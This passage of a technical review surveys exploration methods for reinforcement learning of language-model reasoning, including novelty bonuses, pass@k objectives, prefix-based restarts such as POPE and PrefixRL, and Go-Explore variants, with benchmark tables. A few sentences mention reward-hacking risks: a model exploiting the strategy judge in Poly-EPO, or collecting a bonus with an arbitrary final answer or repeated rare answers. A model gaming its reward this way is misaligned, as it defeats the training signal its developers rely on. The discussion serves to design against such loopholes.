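where f(s_i) is the coin-flip network's output at token i and d is 20. The sum includes only tokens that pass three filters:

1. The program keeps the 30% of tokens in each answer with the highest estimates (20% for database queries).
2. It drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It drops material that has nothing to do with solving the problem, such as repetition, rare characters and, in mathematics, Python code.

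The third filter was necessary because the network gave high estimates to unusual lines of reasoning but also to technical terms and Python code, which the model could not run. Without this filter, pass@k averaged 63.8 over six mathematics benchmarks, below the 65.8 of GRPO with no bonus. The average was 65.6 without the first two filters and 67.4 with all three. The benefit of the bonus therefore depends on people deciding in advance which kinds of novelty to ignore.

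The program calculates how many standard deviations each answer's B is above its group's average and sets negative results to 0. It multiplies the result by a weight of at most 0.4 and adds the product to the ordinary advantage. It caps this increase at half the size of that advantage, so novelty can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer but can't turn it into a reward. Suppose one answer in eight is correct, so its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. At the maximum weight, a wrong answer whose B is two standard deviations above average would rise to +0.42 without the cap, but the cap holds it at −0.19.

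Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on writing database queries. They trained the Llama model on the Bird dataset but not on a second dataset, Spider.

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025, solved out of 60 in 256 attempts | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37 | 75.1 | 94.6 |
| GRPO | 38 | 74.6 | 82.9 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42 | 74.9 | 85.6 |
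| DAPO | 40 | 75.9 | 87.2 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 43 | 76.1 | 88.5 |

On AIME, the models trained with MERCI solve five or six more problems than the starting model, which suggests that their coverage at k = 256 is higher. These gains are small, though, and DAPO gains three problems without the bonus. On Spider, the bonus recovers less than a quarter of the 11.7 points that GRPO lost. The trained model is still 9 points behind the starting model at only 16 attempts, so the bonus did not even preserve coverage on this benchmark.

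The GRPO runs also lasted only 120 steps, because Zhang and colleagues had seen pass@k fall sharply in longer ones. When they continued plain GRPO to step 260, its average pass@k dropped from 65.8 to 61.6. They do not report a result for MERCI at that length, so it is unclear whether the bonus would prevent this drop or only delay it.

According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead use random network distillation (RND), in which the bonus is a network's prediction error, to encourage a language model to try different lines of reasoning. RND needs extra networks, which Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, consider a serious complication at the scale of language models. Random text could also act like the television showing static, since every new string of gibberish is an unfamiliar input.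 The later comparisons of exploration methods discussed below leave out RND, so they don't show how it would affect coverage.

### Final answers

A mathematics problem may have countless written solutions, but a model gives relatively few different final answers to it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports an average of fewer than 50 per question, even from a large number of samples. Ordinary counting works again at this scale. The researchers give an answer a to question x the bonus

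b(x, a) = min{ 1, √(1/N(x, a)) }

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer during training. This is an upper-confidence bonus, which favours options whose value is still uncertain. A program treats mathematically equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same. The bonus changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and leaves out the tokens of the final answer, since otherwise the model could collect it by ending a familiar solution with an arbitrary number.

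With this bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B solved more of their training questions than with GRPO alone, but their test scores did not consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the bonus rewards repeated mistakes. Repeated tries are useful in a game with random outcomes, but a checker gives the same answer the same verdict every time. Repeating a wrong answer therefore provides no new information, yet the model still receives a bonus of 0.71 when the count is 2 and 0.58 when it is 3.

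Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer with a count below four and negative for one with a count above four. If every answer in a group is correct, the program switches off the bonus, which would otherwise penalise the model for repeating a right answer. This version had the best test results in most settings.

It still has a loophole. The model could earn the bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group, which would be new relative to the past but not varied. A second version therefore ignores the past and penalises repetition within the group:

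b_i = −(1/n) × (number of other answers in the group that match answer i)

Under the group penalty, if five answers in a group of eight agree, each of the five loses 4/8 = 0.5. On unsolved questions, a group of eight contained on average 4.8 different answers under GRPO, 4.9 with the historical bonus and 5.4 with the group penalty. Models trained with the group penalty solved fewer training questions than those trained with the historical bonus, but by the end of training they did better when given many attempts.

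The paper also includes a theoretical analysis of when counting final answers can replace counting lines of reasoning. Suppose K lines of reasoning lead to only m different answers. In the worst case, a learner may still have to try on the order of K lines, because what it learns from one may not apply to others that end in the same answer. If what it learns does carry over, its total loss after T attempts grows roughly with √(mT), regardless of K. A language model probably meets this condition only in part, since different arguments for the same wrong answer can contain different mistakes.

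The measure can't distinguish two different routes to the same answer, and it doesn't apply to proofs or programs, which have no short final answer to compare. The evidence on coverage is also incomplete. The researchers compared plain reinforcement learning on the training questions with an equal number of samples from the base model. More questions were solved during training at first, but sampling from the base model eventually solved more. They compared the bonuses only with GRPO, and their test curves stop at k = 32, while base models often catch up only at larger k. The bonuses lose less coverage than GRPO does, but these comparisons can't establish whether they keep all of the base model's coverage.

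### Differences in internal representation

Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty with the hidden states of the language model itself. They average the hidden states over all the tokens in an answer and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, h. Given earlier answers with lists h_1 to h_m, the novelty of a new one is

novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + h_1h_1ᵀ + … + h_mh_mᵀ

The matrix Σ records which directions the earlier answers have covered, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. Suppose each list has only two numbers, λ is 1, and the lists for three earlier answers were all (1, 0). Then Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. A fourth answer at (1, 0) scores 1/4, while one at (0, 1) scores 1. In this case the score works like a count, but it also gives intermediate values to answers that partly resemble earlier ones.

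The researchers first tested their method, RepExp, without any training. A fixed model generated a large pool of answers, and RepExp chose a few to check, each time picking the one least like those already picked. The researchers measured efficiency by how many answers they had to check before finding a correct one. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp was over 50% more efficient than random selection on two mathematics benchmarks, a programming benchmark and a number puzzle. The gains were largest on the hardest questions. Small models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their hidden states capture less about an answer. RepExp also failed to help when the pool was sampled at high temperature, and the researchers suspect this was because incoherent answers looked novel.

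These selection results show that hidden states contain useful information about which answers are worth checking. They can't show an increase in coverage, because RepExp picks only from answers the model has already generated. As in Foster and colleagues' theory, the method reduces the number of checks but not the amount of generated text. In a test on generated protein sequences, with structure-prediction software used in place of expensive laboratory work, RepExp reduced the average number of checks from 240.3 to 6.7.

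In another experiment without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to steer generation by raising the scores of tokens that would lead to unfamiliar hidden states. They tested this on 200 hard mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling at small budgets, but more once the budget exceeded roughly 512 to 640 attempts. Both methods use the same model without further training, so the experiment compares steering directly with the base model at large k. The result suggests that steering can reach some answers ordinary sampling misses, but it covers only one model and one benchmark. Steering also requires at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

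For training, they added the novelty score to the reward:

reward = correctness + β × hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

Here Σ includes all the answers in the current group, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The program starts a new Σ for each batch, so the bonus doesn't take answers from earlier batches into account. An approach that the model has tried a hundred times before still gets a high score if no other answer in the group resembles it. The bonus is therefore closer to the penalty for repeated final answers than to the count bonus in Montezuma's Revenge.

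They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it with up to 256 attempts per problem (k). At large k, the GRPO model had a lower pass rate than the base model on MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2024, consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. The model trained with RepExp solved as many AIME problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. They claim less of an advantage over the base model, saying that RepExp is "competitive" with it at every k and preserves or improves its pass rate when k is large. These results are good evidence that the bonus can preserve coverage, but they don't establish how much RepExp adds.

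Tuyls and colleagues ran a second test of whether RepExp does more than sharpen. They took one answer to each MATH question from each model and measured how likely the base model was to write it. GRPO's answers were more likely under the base model than the base model's own, while RepExp's were less likely, so pure sharpening can't describe RepExp's style. This is only weak evidence of new abilities, because the test includes wrong answers as well as correct ones, and rambling text is also unlikely under the base model.

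### Groups that are accurate and varied

The bonuses so far score each answer separately and add the result to its reward or advantage. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of answers. For a set of n answers, the score is

score = (share of answers that are correct) × (number of different strategies / n)

Because the two factors multiply, a set of varied failures scores 0, and four copies of one correct solution score only 0.25.

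A separate language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, judges which answers share a strategy. It is instructed to group them by overall approach and by the methods used at key steps, and to ignore wording, arithmetic slips and the final answer. The model being trained sometimes wrote unintelligible text or guessed an answer without any reasoning. The judge puts these responses in a separate group that doesn't count towards variety. MERCI's third filter offers the same kind of protection, but here it depends on a language model's judgment, and the researchers warn that the trained model may learn to exploit the judge.

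For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and the program scores all 70 possible sets of four. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all 70. Suppose seven answers are correct and use the same strategy, while the eighth is wrong but uses a different one. Sets without the eighth answer score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and sets with it score 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. The wrong answer has an advantage of +0.0625, and each correct one has −0.009. The method can therefore encourage a different strategy that hasn't yet produced a correct answer, even on a problem the model already solves. An added bonus would do this only if its weight were high enough.

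Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. They compared Poly-EPO with plain GRPO and with a version of GRPO that uses the same judge to add a bonus for rare strategies. The base model began to overtake both GRPO versions at k = 32, so a reasonable measure of novelty was not enough to preserve coverage. Poly-EPO's scores kept rising more strongly with k. The researchers report pass@k gains of up to 20% but give no figure for its lead over the base model. Part of Poly-EPO's advantage over GRPO may come from a difference in how the two runs treated answer length in the update.

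The number of different strategies among correct answers fell with GRPO after about 200 steps, stayed flat with the added bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. The same judge counted these strategies and supplied the training signal, so some increase was to be expected. Orney and colleagues also found signs of greater diversity when they compared answers token by token, without the judge, as those from Poly-EPO diverged earlier than those from GRPO.

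In two artificial tasks with unlimited solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. One task was to find a pair of numbers that fits an equation such as y = x² + 3x + 7. Every different pair counted as a different strategy, even though a person would find both (1, 11) and (2, 17) the same way, by choosing x and working out y. The result shows that the method produces whatever kind of variety its measure rewards, which isn't necessarily a variety of ideas.

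### Groups with no correct answer

Exploration matters most when every answer in a group is wrong, because ordinary GRPO then produces no update. The formulas above show what each method does in that case.

| Method | How novelty enters the update | Effect when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MERCI | added to the advantage, up to a cap | none, because the cap is 0 |
| Final-answer bonuses | added to the advantage | favours rarer answers |
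| RepExp | added to the reward | favours answers unlike the rest of the group |
| GRPO with strategy bonus | added to the reward | favours rarer strategies |
| Poly-EPO | multiplied by the share of correct answers | none, because every set scores 0 |

MERCI and Poly-EPO can keep a model from narrowing its range of answers on problems it sometimes solves, but they have no direct effect on problems it always fails. The other methods still change the model when all its answers are wrong. With RepExp, the change may even be large, because the rewards then differ only by the bonus, and standard GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which enlarges a small difference to the size of an ordinary advantage.

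Rewarding novelty does not necessarily lead a model to a solution. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has only 24 rooms, so an agent that keeps looking for new ones will eventually come across keys and doors, but a language model can keep producing new wrong arguments indefinitely. The results in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* are somewhat encouraging, because the simple bonus for rare answers improved performance on the training questions more when the data was harder. However, the improvement was relative to GRPO and did not reliably carry over to test questions.

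### Entropy bonuses, looser clipping and pass@k objectives

Some simpler methods increase variety without measuring novelty. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Failing every attempt is also common with the number and length of attempts used in training. In 32 attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens, the same model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the mathematics problems released with *DAPO*.

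The first method combined an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Qu and colleagues tracked the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts. This share stayed close to that of plain reinforcement learning throughout training. Entropy rose uncontrollably early in the run and never returned to normal.

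The second was looser clipping, which raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability and should let the model learn more from a rare success. This also failed to increase the share solved, and entropy rose again. Qu and colleagues attribute the rise to how the model updates on a rare correct answer. A single update can't make the whole answer likely, but it moves a large share of probability from the tokens the model used to favour to a few tokens in the new answer, often words such as "wait" or "maybe" that could lead almost anywhere. The model becomes less certain without having learned the solution, and repeated updates make this worse.

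The third method trains directly on pass@k, so that the model benefits if any of k answers is correct. With n answers to a problem, of which c are correct, each correct answer earns k/n. A wrong answer earns

(k/n) × [1 − C(n−1−c, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1)]

The part in brackets is the chance that k − 1 of the other answers include a correct one. For n = 8, k = 4 and a single success, the correct answer earns 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.21. This gap is smaller than under the ordinary reward, where wrong answers earn nothing. If all eight are wrong, they all earn 0 and the model again learns nothing. In the experiments, raising k lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap, which slows learning on problems where successes are already rare.

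The base model could occasionally solve some of these problems. When Qu and colleagues sampled again, its average success rate on the hard set was 0.57% per answer and its pass@16 was 7.4%. At a success rate of 0.57% on a problem, a model would fail 128 attempts in a row about half the time. Plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone raised their pass@16 to 32.9%, measured with answers up to twice as long as those in training. It evidently found some rare correct answers and learned from them. The three methods did not help it find more, even though the base model could already produce some solutions.

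Qu and colleagues argue more generally that exploration bonuses depend on sampling at least one correct answer. That holds for MERCI and Poly-EPO, but not strictly for the methods that add novelty to the reward or the advantage. Their experiments did not include those methods. The tests are strong evidence against making a model's choice of tokens more random, which in practice resembles the random deviations that failed in Montezuma's Revenge. They are weaker evidence against bonuses for new answers or strategies. None of these papers compares such bonuses with the base model on such hard problems at large k.

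## Starting from partial solutions

When a model never succeeds at a task, training can start it partway through a solution. Go-Explore did this in games by loading a saved state. For a language model, the saved state is a prefix, the beginning of an answer. Giving the model the same prefix again restores the state exactly, and this takes little time because a model processes text much faster than it generates it.

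Agents that edit files or run programs also change things outside the text. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreates those changes by rerunning the agent's saved commands. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets the agent rewind to an earlier state in the middle of a task and keep a note of what it learned from the abandoned attempt.

The harder problem is knowing which prefixes are worth returning to. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to five hard problems and measured how often a model could finish them from different points. The success rate stayed near zero until the prefix contained a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. A prefix is therefore almost useless if it stops just before the idea, and leaves the model little to learn if it stops long after. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score and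 the room give some indication of progress, but a partial mathematical argument has no score to show how far along it is.

### POPE

In POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), Qu and colleagues take the prefix from a human solution. They prepare the training data in three steps:

1. Cut the human solution at several evenly spaced points and let the base model continue from each.
2. Keep the shortest prefix from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
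3. Add a guided version of each problem to the training set, alongside the original. The guided version contains the prefix and an instruction to study it and complete the solution.

The prefix is part of the prompt, so the model learns only from the text it writes itself. Qu and colleagues tested POPE with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 256 hard problems used to test the entropy bonus and looser clipping. The table gives scores in percent. HMMT is a mathematics competition run by Harvard and MIT students.

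| Training data | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard + 256 easy, with guidance | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
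| Hard + 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance raised pass@16 on them by about 10 percentage points, or 25 problems. Because the model had trained on these problems with hints, the HMMT scores are better evidence of a general improvement. Guidance raised those scores by nearly 7 points.

Most of the rise on AIME 2025 that the paper's summary highlights, from 48% to 58%, did not come from guidance. Training with guidance and 256 easy problems reached 58%, and the same mix of problems reached 57% without guidance. With 1,000 easy problems, guidance made almost no difference on AIME but still helped on HMMT.

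Fine-tuning on the same human solutions left pass@1 at 2.0% on the hard problems and lowered it to 33.9% on AIME, well below the base model. Fine-tuning had widened coverage in the earlier comparison with DAPO, but another language model had written those solutions. Human solutions differ greatly in style from a model's own reasoning, and Qu and colleagues found them much more useful as starting points than as fine-tuning data.

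### Transfer to the original problem

The model could hardly have written the human prefix itself, so it is unclear why practising with the prefix should help it solve the problem without one. Qu and colleagues suggest that guided attempts teach the model how to finish from certain favourable situations, so that on the original problem it only has to reach one of them. The backward algorithm uses the same idea, but it gradually moves the starting point back to the beginning, while POPE uses one fixed prefix throughout.

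They think a fixed prefix is enough because reasoning models often restate a problem, check their steps and go back to try something else. So a guided attempt also passes through situations that are close to the original question and that the model could reach without help.

To test this, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the prefix. It then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the original ones at pass@32. This is what the explanation predicts, although the instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

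Other methods rely less on this kind of transfer. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the model writes its attempts with part of a reference solution in view, but the update changes the probability of those attempts given only the original question, with a mathematical correction for the difference between the two prompts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) lengthens or shortens the prefixes to keep the success rate near a target and reduces them to nothing by the end of training. On hard mathematics with equal training compute, it achieved a higher pass@1 than plain GRPO or a fixed prefix, and smaller models gained more.

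### Ray interference

The POPE results also show that training on easy problems can hurt performance on hard ones. Without guidance, adding 256 easy problems lowered pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on tasks that already earn reward at the expense of tasks that don't. All the problems share one set of weights, and at first nearly all the updates come from the easy ones.

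They isolated the effect by training on just two problems, one easy and one hard. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it received no reward until a lucky success and then learned the solution quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model soon mastered it but took far longer to solve the hard one. Adding a guided version of the hard problem instead, about as difficult for the base model as the easy problem, made learning faster than in any other setting.

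They also tried an easy problem closely related to the hard one, but its effect is unclear. The text reports a slight speed-up, while a figure caption says the hard problem took many more steps than it did alone.

In the larger runs, some of the harm could come from less practice on the hard problems, which make up only a fifth of the training set when there are 1,000 easy ones. But lack of practice on the original hard problems can't be the whole explanation, because they make up an even smaller share of the guided mix, about a sixth, and the model still solved them 14.0% of the time.

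This result is some reason to doubt that a model can work its way up from easier problems. It is consistent with the DELTA experiments, where only some of the intermediate puzzles helped with the hardest ones.

### PrefixRL and earlier successes

POPE needs someone to have solved the problem already. PrefixRL, from Setlur and colleagues, can instead use the model's own past successes. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Ordinary training with eight attempts per visit finds a solution about once in 125 visits, uses it for one update and discards it. PrefixRL makes a single round of about 1,000 attempts, saves the correct solution and starts later attempts from parts of it.

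Setlur and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write long reasoning. They selected 1,000 problems that the fine-tuned model had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct answer to each. Cutting each answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length gave them 3,000 prefixed problems, which they used for training together with the 1,000 originals. The update skips the prefix tokens, so the model again learns only from its own continuation.

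Including the compute spent finding the correct answers, PrefixRL needed about half as much compute as the strongest alternative to reach the same training reward. That alternative fine-tuned the model on the same answers before reinforcement learning. At equal total compute, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points for Qwen3-4B. On new problems, PrefixRL raised the Llama model's pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025.

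The lead on AIME also grew with more attempts, from 18 points at k = 8 to 28 at k = 64. Pure sharpening would normally shrink the lead as attempts increase. However, the curves stop at 64 attempts, which may be too few for the base model to catch up.

Training only on prefixed problems also improved performance on the original problems, an effect Setlur and colleagues call back-generalization. The model did more than memorise the missing beginning. For one problem, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its continuations. During training, it used that theorem less and Dirichlet's theorem more, which fewer than 2% of its answers had used at the start. Its answers to the original problem shifted in the same way.

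In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on one problem with a related problem and its full solution in the prompt. This raised pass@4 to 63% on the first problem and to 60% on the related one, which the model had never been trained to solve. Ordinary training on the first problem alone raised pass@4 on that problem to only 18%. Putting an unrelated problem in the prompt brought no such gain. The experiment covers just a few problems.

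Setlur and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, ordinary training needs a number of samples exponential in the length of the answer, while PrefixRL needs only a polynomial number. But the proof assumes that correct answers are already available. In practice, PrefixRL finds them by sampling complete answers from the beginning, without resets, so it makes much better use of a rare success but doesn't make the first one easier to find. A problem that the model solves once in a million attempts would still take about a million attempts to enter the training set.

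The answers can also come from another model. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for Llama as its own prefixes and took less compute to collect. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) uses prefixes from models smaller than the one in training. Some of these prefixes are misleading, but the model eventually learns to recover from most of them. The prefixes also produce more groups with both right and wrong answers, which suggests that a prefix can help by adding variety as well as by supplying correct steps.

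### Archives that grow during training

Go-Explore kept adding to its archive as it played, and some newer methods do the same during reinforcement learning for language models. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) developed one such method, VSR (variance-driven state resampling), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. VSR saves prefixes from recent successful attempts and discards them after a set number of training steps, so the archive stays current as the model changes.

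To decide where to start, Wang and colleagues ask which mix of starting points gives the least noisy update for a fixed number of attempts. Under simplifying assumptions, a state s should receive a share of the attempts proportional to

d(s) × σ(s)

where d(s) is how often the model reaches the state and σ(s) is the standard deviation of the reward from there. States from which the model always succeeds or always fails have a σ of 0, so they receive no attempts.

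Measuring σ would require many extra attempts, so VSR estimates it from where the prefix ends. If the model solves the original problem with probability p₀, and the prefix covers a fraction α of a successful attempt, the estimated chance of success is

p̂ = (1 − α) × p₀ + α

and the estimate of σ is √(p̂(1 − p̂)). For a problem that the model solves one time in eight, this is 0.33 at the beginning of the attempt, 0.5 at 43% of the way through and 0.28 at 90%. VSR would therefore start most often near the middle. As the model improves, p₀ rises and the best starting point moves towards the beginning, much as it does in the backward algorithm.

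Wang and colleagues tested VSR on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and BabyAI, a grid world with tasks such as fetching a key to open a door. In these tests, the archive contained only the model's own attempts. They compared VSR with GiGPO, a method related to GRPO and designed for agents.

| Model and task | Base model | GiGPO | GiGPO with VSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sokoban | 9.4% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
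| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BabyAI average | 14.1% | 30.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 17.2% | 21.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BabyAI average | 14.9% | 42.9% | 49.1% |

Most of these figures come from single training runs. Choosing saved prefixes at random gave 46.1% on BabyAI with the smaller model, so choosing them more carefully added little in that run. Freezing the archive early in training gave only 36.7%. The base models already solved between 9% and 21% of the tasks, so successes were not especially rare.

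The researchers chose mathematics problems with a low success rate, so they had to fill the archive at the start with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. For a 3B Llama model, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 15.4% with GRPO to 19.1%. For a 7B Qwen model, it rose only from 36.1% to 37.6%, and the base version had scored 37.2%. The Llama model reached 17.1% when it started from a fixed set of the same DeepSeek prefixes, chosen at random, so the borrowed solutions alone accounted for about half of its gain over GRPO.

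Zhu and colleagues also reuse the model's own attempts. If one or two of eight attempts succeed, their method starts new attempts from part of a successful one. If six or seven succeed, it starts from part of a failed one, which makes the task harder. It adjusts how much of the earlier attempt it reuses to bring the success rate close to 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, a 14B model trained this way matched the ordinary run's best score of 27.4% in half the time and reached a best score of 29.5%.

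The method discards any group in which all eight attempts fail, so it can't start learning a problem until an attempt succeeds. In a mathematics test with a 4B model, the full method reached its peak training score 1.92 times as fast as the ordinary run. When only the rarely solved problems were given prefixes, it was 1.13 times as fast. Most of the benefit therefore depended on making harder the problems that the model almost always solved, which *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) also does.

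*Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) tries to learn from groups of attempts that all failed. In one such group, on a household task, one agent had reached the kitchen, taken the right mug and approached the fridge, while the others had picked up a wrong object or searched in irrelevant places. The method groups equivalent situations from different attempts, much like Go-Explore's cells. It rates each set of situations by how often attempts later succeeded from there, how often they went in circles and which milestones they had passed. It uses these ratings to reward promising beginnings but does not restart attempts from them.

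### Letting a language model choose the state

A language model can also judge which states look promising. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) used GPT-4 for the three decisions that Go-Explore left to chance or hand-written rules: which state to return to, which actions to try and which new states to keep. The model's weights do not change, so this is a search method rather than a training method.

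One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test puzzles within 150 operations and was on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows each line to its end before trying the next. In Coin Collector, a text game set in a maze, Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method to find the coin. Lu and colleagues then replaced some of GPT-4's decisions with random ones. The table gives success rates on the Game of 24, a BabyAI task and a text-based cooking game.

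| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Go-Explore | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Keeps every state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-4's choice of actions mattered most. Its choice of states also seemed to help in the longer tasks, although the BabyAI and cooking results come from only 25 trials each. Classic Go-Explore did badly partly because these tests allowed few steps (250 in BabyAI), whereas it had used hundreds of millions in Atari games.

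*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* introduces GLoW, which chooses a state to start from by looking at whole attempts. It keeps the five highest-scoring attempts and asks a language model where they got stuck and what might lie beyond. For example, if several of them end at the same troll, the state just before it may be valuable even though no attempt has scored from there. GLoW then makes three attempts from the chosen state. Before each one, it compares earlier attempts to work out which actions helped.

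The researchers tested GLoW on ten text adventure games. The table shows average scores in five of them. ReAct is a simple agent that writes out its reasoning before each action and always starts from the beginning. XTX is a version of Go-Explore that trains its own networks for each game.

| Game | ReAct | Intelligent Go-Explore | GLoW | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps allowed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800,000 |
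| Zork1 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
| Deephome | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Ludicorp | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Enchanter | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |

GLoW had the best score of any language-model method in seven of the ten games, and came close to XTX in two of these five games with 800 times fewer steps. The ability to return to earlier states does not fully explain these results, because Intelligent Go-Explore can also do this and did slightly worse than ReAct on Zork1. Zork1 is famous and has walkthroughs online, so the language model may have been trained on some of the answers.

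### Borrowed and discovered starting points

Go-Explore found its own routes without any solutions to start from, while POPE relies on human-written solutions for its coverage. The other methods fall between these two.

| Method | Source of starting points | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | human solutions | a written solution to each problem |
| PrefixRL | earlier correct answers | at least one success per problem |
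| VSR on puzzles | the model's recent successes | occasional successes |
| VSR on mathematics | DeepSeek-R1, then the model itself | solutions from a stronger model |
| Zhu and colleagues | attempts from the current run | at least one success in eight |
| Intelligent Go-Explore, GLoW | any state the agent has visited | states that a language model can judge |

The closest parallels to Go-Explore in language-model training come from problems where every attempt receives a graded score. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) keeps an archive of up to 1,000 earlier results and chooses the next starting point by the formula

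score(s) = Q(s) + c × scale × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward reached in one step from state s, P(s) is larger for states with higher rewards, n(s) counts earlier visits to s, and T counts all the states expanded so far. The constant c and the range of rewards in the archive (scale) set the size of the exploration term. After nine visits, this term is a tenth of its value for an unvisited state with the same P(s), so the search gradually moves on to less-visited states. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) uses a similar archive of 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve, an earlier system. It found that a larger archive improved the final results as compute increased.

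These methods build on their own discoveries, but they need a score that separates a slightly better program from a slightly worse one. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 can't rank unfinished attempts. Go-Explore could also save a room because it was new, even if reaching it had earned no points. *Go-Browse* (2025), which collects training data for web agents, can similarly save new pages because each page has its own address. Intelligent Go-Explore could save new states in the Game of 24, where a state is just the few numbers left to combine.

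A half-finished proof has no such short description, and a new argument may be wrong. Wang and colleagues saved prefixes only from successful attempts because, on hard problems, longer prefixes from failed attempts were more likely to lead to another group of answers that were all wrong.

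## What better exploration could add to further scaling

More reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores by making it reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or by enabling it to solve problems it can't solve today in any practical number of samples. Better exploration matters most for the second, so its value depends partly on how much scores can still improve after the first.

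### The room within existing coverage

The sampling-efficiency gap that Yue and colleagues measured gives a rough estimate of how much a model could improve without discovering new solutions. On the Omni-MATH test, the base model solved 69.1% of problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), while the GRPO model's pass@1 was 25.1%. Reliably solving every problem that the base model solved at least once would therefore raise pass@1 by 44 points. The base model did not solve the remaining 30.9% of problems, or about 254, in any of its 256 attempts.

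Training could not gain all 44 points, because some of the base model's successes are guesses. Training can teach the model to repeat a guessed answer on a problem it practises, but not to guess correctly on a new one. The hand checks on other benchmarks found a valid derivation for most of the hardest problems, so probably only a minority of the successes are guesses. Even if a fifth of the 69.1% were guesses, about 30 points would remain.

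The main obstacle to using this room for improvement is poor generalisation. When the GRPO run continued, single-attempt accuracy rose about five times as much on the training problems as on the test problems. Exploration can help by keeping the model from dropping useful approaches, but more varied problems or a stronger base model can also help.

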